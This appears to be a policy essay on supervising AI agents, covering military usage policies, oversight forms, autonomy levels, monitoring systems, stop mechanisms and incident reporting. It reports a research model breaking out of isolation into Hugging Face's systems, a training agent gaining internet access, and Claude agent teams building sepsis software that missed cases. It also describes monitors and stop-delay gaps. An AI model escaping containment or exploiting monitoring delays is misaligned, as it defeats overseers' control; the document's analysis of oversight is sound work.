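One argument for a supplier's usage policy is that the developer knows best how its model fails. Amodei told the Pentagon in January that Anthropic's proposals came from its understanding of Claude's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Anthropic's policy excludes uses for which Claude "has not been developed or is not ready", much as a car manufacturer excludes heavy rain from a driving feature's operational design domain. A policy can also set limits on new technology before lawmakers do.

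The Pentagon objects to a private company having a veto over lawful military operations. One official said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, and the official feared that the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei said the company had never objected to particular operations. Commanders still need to know which uses a supplier permits before an operation begins. A usage policy also does little to protect civilians if the supplier cannot monitor or enforce it.

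A contract can add technical safeguards and set remedies for both sides. It could require the Pentagon to keep records of the model's recommendations and the supplier to give notice before changing the model. However, each supplier negotiates its own terms, and the public may see only extracts. OpenAI could end its contract if the Pentagon broke the terms, but this would not undo a strike already carried out. Suppliers also have less leverage to insist on limits while the September ruling stands. Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic could face the same choice between accepting the Pentagon's demands and being designated a risk.

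A military directive can set rules for the people who make targeting decisions. The Pentagon determines how many analysts review a target, what they see and how long they have, and one directive could apply to every supplier's model. The main weakness of a directive is that the Pentagon would be regulating itself and could later relax the rules. Congress could make them harder to relax by putting the central requirements into law.

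The directive is the best place for the duty to supervise, provided the Pentagon extends it to target development. Contracts should support the directive by requiring suppliers to disclose known failures and help with testing. In the warehouse case, the extended directive could require an analyst to open the original reports, check whether the three sources are independent and look for civilians nearby before the target reaches the commander. A supplier could recommend these checks, but only the armed forces can give the analyst the three hours they take.

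## Overseeing agents with open-ended tasks

The Pentagon can decide in advance what its analysts must check because it knows what targeting involves. A company that gives its staff a general-purpose agent usually can't do this, because each user sets a new task. An office manager might ask the agent to organise a two-day conference for 80 people one day and tidy up a customer database the next. The agent uses the same browser, email account and company card for both jobs, and may take hundreds of steps before anyone looks at the result.

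### Four forms of oversight

The office manager could approve every action, or let the agent work and interrupt it when something goes wrong. If the manager approves every action, nobody has to list the dangerous ones in advance, but the agent can do nothing while it waits. Monitoring is faster, and software can do some of it, but someone has to notice a problem before it causes damage.

Limits set in advance restrict what the agent can do, whatever its task. The company might cap spending at £5,000 per job and give the agent no access to payroll. Software enforces these limits even when nobody is watching. However, the limits have to be loose enough for every legitimate task users might set, so they still allow some mistakes. Under a £5,000 cap, for example, the agent could spend £4,900 on the wrong hotel.

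Designers can also make the agent prefer reversible actions, such as saving a draft instead of sending an email. According to *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), reversibility depends on the tool and on how difficult or expensive the action is to undo in practice, not on who authorised it. For example, a non-refundable booking is still non-refundable if a manager approves it. Some actions are reversible only for a limited time, such as a hotel booking with free cancellation until Friday.

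| Form of oversight | If the person does nothing | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | The agent waits | It can prevent any mistake the person recognises | People may stop reading the requests |
| Monitoring with interruption | The agent continues | The agent can work quickly | People may notice too late |
| Advance limits | The agent continues within the limits | They cap some kinds of damage without anyone's attention | They permit mistakes within the limits |
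| Preference for reversible actions | The agent continues, and people can undo its work for a time | People have longer to find mistakes | Some tasks need irreversible actions |

Approval and monitoring depend on human attention, which often failed in cars and missile batteries. Limits and reversibility depend on it less, but they mostly reduce the harm from mistakes and can't ensure that the agent does what the user wanted. A company would therefore normally combine all four.

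### A job of 200 actions

Suppose organising the conference takes 200 actions. At ten seconds each, reviewing them all takes about 33 minutes, but the manager has to be available 200 times. Ten seconds is enough to see that the agent wants to open a hotel's website, but not to check whether the hotel's largest room holds 80 people.

Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports that users approve 93% of permission requests from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. At that rate, the manager would refuse 14 of the 200 actions. Someone who nearly always clicks "yes" can easily stop reading the requests, though the high approval rate may only mean that most of the actions were fine.

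The manager could review only irreversible actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 0.8% of agents' actions are irreversible, or one or two in 200. Organising a conference probably involves more payments and outgoing emails than the software work that dominates Anthropic's data, so suppose 12 of the 200 are irreversible. Reviewing them at ten seconds each takes two minutes. If the manager still spends 33 minutes, each action gets about two minutes and 47 seconds, enough to open the hotel's contract and check the date.

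Nobody reviews the other 188 actions. If each of the 200 actions has an independent 0.5% chance of containing a mistake, the job has a 63% chance of at least one, and 94% of mistakes will be in the unreviewed actions. The manager will discover some of these later. For example, if the agent misreads the date at action 15, the manager may notice when approving the deposit at action 90, but the agent will then have to redo much of the work in between. If the agent drops the best venue because its website loads slowly, the manager will see a sensible shortlist and may never learn that the venue is missing.

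Individually harmless actions can also cause harm in combination. The agent might collect people's dietary and medical needs, save them in a spreadsheet in the conference folder and then share the folder with all 80 guests. OpenAI argues that checking individual actions is no longer enough for models that work for hours or days, because it doesn't reveal the intent behind the whole sequence. At each of the 12 approvals, the manager therefore needs to see both the proposed action and a short account of the work so far.

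Software can take over some of the approvals. The programmer Simon Willison considers Claude Code's automatic mode better than constantly asking people to confirm actions, but points out that it would have let the action through in 11% of cases. That failure rate may be acceptable for actions someone can undo, but it is high for large payments or permanent deletions.

### Levels of autonomy for agents

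*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) classifies agents by the user's role and defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without the user's involvement.

| Level | User's role | How the agent might organise the conference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The manager plans the work, and the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | They share the work, and the manager can take over any part |
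| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads but asks which city and budget the manager prefers |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or needs consent, such as for a deposit |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the manager can only read the log or switch it off |

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts these levels and cites SAE's driving levels as an example of how regulation can be based on such scales. The comparison is useful because both scales describe what a person is expected to do. But a driving level is assigned to a feature within its operational design domain, while an agent's level can change several times during one job. The conference agent might compare 40 hotels without asking anyone, consult the manager about the city and then wait for consent to pay.

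Feng and colleagues partly solve this problem by proposing certificates that state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. An outside body would issue a certificate for a particular model, set of tools and environment, and the developer would have to renew it if any of these changed. The Pentagon similarly requires a new review when a weapon's missions or targets change substantially. Renewal would be awkward for a general agent, though, because a user might connect a new tool halfway through a job.

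The two scales also differ on failure. A level 4 car must be able to reach a minimal risk condition by itself. A level 5 agent keeps trying to solve whatever problem it meets, and the user has only an emergency off-switch. The definition does not require the agent to leave its work in a safe state. A high level on the agent scale also does not imply great ability, because Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice. A developer could let a poor agent run at level 5 or make an excellent one ask permission for everything.

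A lower level of autonomy isn't necessarily much safer. Feng and colleagues observe that if a user can let a level 4 agent do something risky with one simple approval, its risk is similar to that of a level 5 agent. They leave open how to prevent people from approving actions without thinking, and how an agent can reliably recognise which actions need approval.

### How people supervise a coding agent

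Anthropic studied how much freedom people give agents, using data from Claude Code and almost a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, but users can switch to automatic approval. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions chose automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share exceeded 40%.

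Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) This suggests that as people learn how the agent behaves, they move from approving its actions to monitoring them, rather than giving up supervision.

But users may interrupt an agent for reasons other than safety. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% of interruptions were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also have set harder tasks, which need more correction. The study didn't measure how many harmful actions users failed to stop, the figure a regulator would most want.

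Claude Code also stopped by itself to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. This helps because nobody has to be watching at the right moment, but it works only when the agent recognises that it is unsure.

Among agents built by other companies, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Complex tasks therefore had less human oversight, even though mistakes in them were probably harder to find. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes counted a person as involved when none was.

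The data come from one developer's models in late 2025 and early 2026, and nearly half of the actions by other companies' agents were in software engineering, where people can test the result. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, so we can infer little from the interruption rates about jobs that run for hours. The longest turns were getting longer, however, and the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months.

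Anthropic concludes that governments should not require people to approve every action an agent takes, because this would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company sells agents, so it has an interest in fewer approvals, but the evidence about tired supervisors supports its view. The argument is weaker for irreversible actions, where an interruption may come too late. A law could require approval for those actions and let companies choose how to supervise the rest.

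### Responsibility in a team of agents

Supervision becomes harder when several agents share a job. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether teams of Claude agents behaved as safely as a single agent using the same model. In one task, the agents had to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

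It was impossible to meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so treating just 27 of the sepsis patients and discharging everyone else would already cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents had to decide how many missed cases to accept in order to save money.

In the basic team, a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents. Srinivasan and colleagues compared this team with a single agent on five Claude models, typically running each combination about 30 times. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the share of sepsis cases that the team's software caught was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about five for Opus 4.1 and one for Sonnet 4.6.

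The pattern was different in a second task, where the agents built a news recommender and the most-viewed articles were mainly misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company therefore can't predict how safely a team of agents will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

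Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to "diffusion of responsibility", in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete software, discover that it harmed patients and try to fix it. Across the five models, the single agent's average advantage fell from 24 points to four after the researchers controlled for these behaviours. The explanation worked less well for the news recommender.

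Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the whole system's safety, with authority to change any file, and to have the manager agent write a safety specification for every agent. A similar arrangement also worked best when teams using Opus 4.1 wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients.

The study covers only Claude models, and another Claude model classified the agents' behaviour from their transcripts. It didn't include human supervisors, but it suggests they could make the mistake of checking each agent's work without checking how the parts fit together. For example, if one agent books the conference hotel, another the trains and a third the catering, the manager might approve each booking separately without noticing that the trains arrive after the first session.

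### Monitoring and a central stop

A developer can also supervise agents, at least those running on its own computers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company monitors models in training and testing. Simple detectors continuously examine the model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they alert the responsible staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, which makes the safer option the default. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the activity it covers.

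On 20 September, an agent in training gained limited internet access, and the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. A person began to review the case three minutes later, but the job was stopped only after two and a half hours, so most of the delay came after human review had begun.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains that the system marks the job as stopped and refuses its next request for output. This method works even if the researcher forgot to include a stop function, but it can't shorten the time people take to decide whether to stop a job.

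Even a 35-second delay in fully stopping agents can matter. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI has used 10,000 agents together on a mathematics problem. If each agent took one action every five seconds, the group could take 70,000 actions during that delay.

The closest counterpart in vehicles is the "remote termination" in the UK's paper, which disables a driving feature from a distance. A controlled stop is also meant to leave the car in a stable state, while Control Room only cuts off the model's output. Cutting off output is usually enough for research in a closed environment, where an unfinished job harms nobody. It would be less suitable for an agent halfway through running a payroll. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI has separate shutdown arrangements for services its customers use.

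If Control Room fails, all the research jobs it covers lose their output. This is a sensible precaution for research, but a self-driving car that braked in its lane whenever it lost contact with a control centre would be dangerous.

### Review before each stage of release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's lifecycle into three stages, which are research, internal deployment and external deployment. The model and its safeguards must both pass a review before the model moves to the next stage, 日本時事新聞 reports. OpenAI strengthened its requirements after one of its research models broke out of isolation in July and entered Hugging Face's systems.

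During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust training alone to prevent harm. Before employees use the model for real work, OpenAI tests it, partly by replaying records of past programming work. Once employees are using it, the model can access the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. After public release, OpenAI also investigates misuse and harmful behaviour that its immediate safeguards missed.

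Car manufacturers also test in stages, but under the 1958 Agreement an outside authority has to approve the result. OpenAI's reviews are internal, although a committee of its foundation's board oversees them and outsiders test the most capable models. This arrangement is closer to the American system, in which manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

A successful internal stage is also weaker evidence for a general agent than a successful road test is for a driving feature. Buyers of a motorway driving feature will use it on motorways, so a test on a similar road remains relevant after the feature is sold. Replaying programmers' work can show how a model handles code, but members of the public will also ask it to organise conferences and pay staff.

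### What a safety case can claim

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Ideally the documentation would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". The company doubts that safety cases for AI training can easily become as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

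A safety case may fit a model's training better than its use. During training, the developer chooses the tasks, tools and network connections, so it can claim that the model has no route to the internet and that staff can stop it within a stated time, and engineers can test both claims. Once customers use the model as a general agent, they choose the tasks and many of the conditions.

The developer could still make claims that hold for any task. For example, it could argue that the conference agent cannot spend more than £5,000 without approval, and support this with tests of the payment system. That claim covers overspending but not other harms, such as the agent sending every guest an insulting email.

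A developer could also make a conditional claim, such as that the agent is acceptably safe for drafting documents when it has no access to email or payments. The evidence for this claim would apply only to deployments that meet those conditions. Feng and colleagues suggest adding an "autonomy case", an argument that an agent never exceeds a certain level of autonomy. A developer might use one to show that the agent always consults its user before a high-stakes decision. Consulting the user reduces the risk only if the user knows enough to give a good answer.

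No one could credibly argue in a safety case that a general agent is acceptably safe for every task. The acceptable risk of a mistake is much lower for ordering a hospital's drugs than for choosing a conference menu. Such an agent also has no single human benchmark, unlike a driving feature, which can be compared with human drivers.

### Reporting incidents without an agreed definition

Vehicle regulators can usually recognise a crash without knowing the purpose of the trip. Incidents involving AI agents are harder to identify. Suppose an agent deletes 300 customer records and someone restores them from a backup an hour later. If the user asked for the deletion and then changed their mind, the agent did nothing wrong. If the agent misunderstood the request, it made a mistake but caused little lasting harm. If it had no permission to delete anything, a safeguard failed.

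OpenAI investigates safeguard failures whether or not they cause harm, and discloses them when it considers this possible and appropriate, according to 日本時事新聞. Any employee can propose publishing a case, and an internal safety group settles disagreements. Although the scope for investigation is broad, the company decides what the public learns.

The law addresses much larger harms. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers "catastrophic" risks under California law and "systemic" risks under the EU's AI Act. California's threshold is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The deleted customer records would fall far below that threshold, as would most failures that developers could learn from.

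Reporting can still be useful without a common definition. The account of the September incident, for instance, gives other developers a reason to measure how long people take to decide whether to stop an agent, as well as how quickly software detects a problem. But the number of reports means little. If one company reports 400 incidents a year and another reports four, the first may have worse agents, better monitoring or a broader definition. Vehicle data, such as Tesla's incomplete crash records, have a milder version of this problem.

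Regulators could start by requiring companies to report events that are recognisable whatever the task, such as an agent exceeding its spending limit, using data it has no permission to use, taking an irreversible action without the required approval or continuing to work after a stop order. Companies would also have to report how many actions their agents took, so that a large company didn't look dangerous merely because of its size. These reports would not include an agent that booked the wrong hotel but stayed within its limits, so companies would still need users to report the mistakes that only users can recognise.
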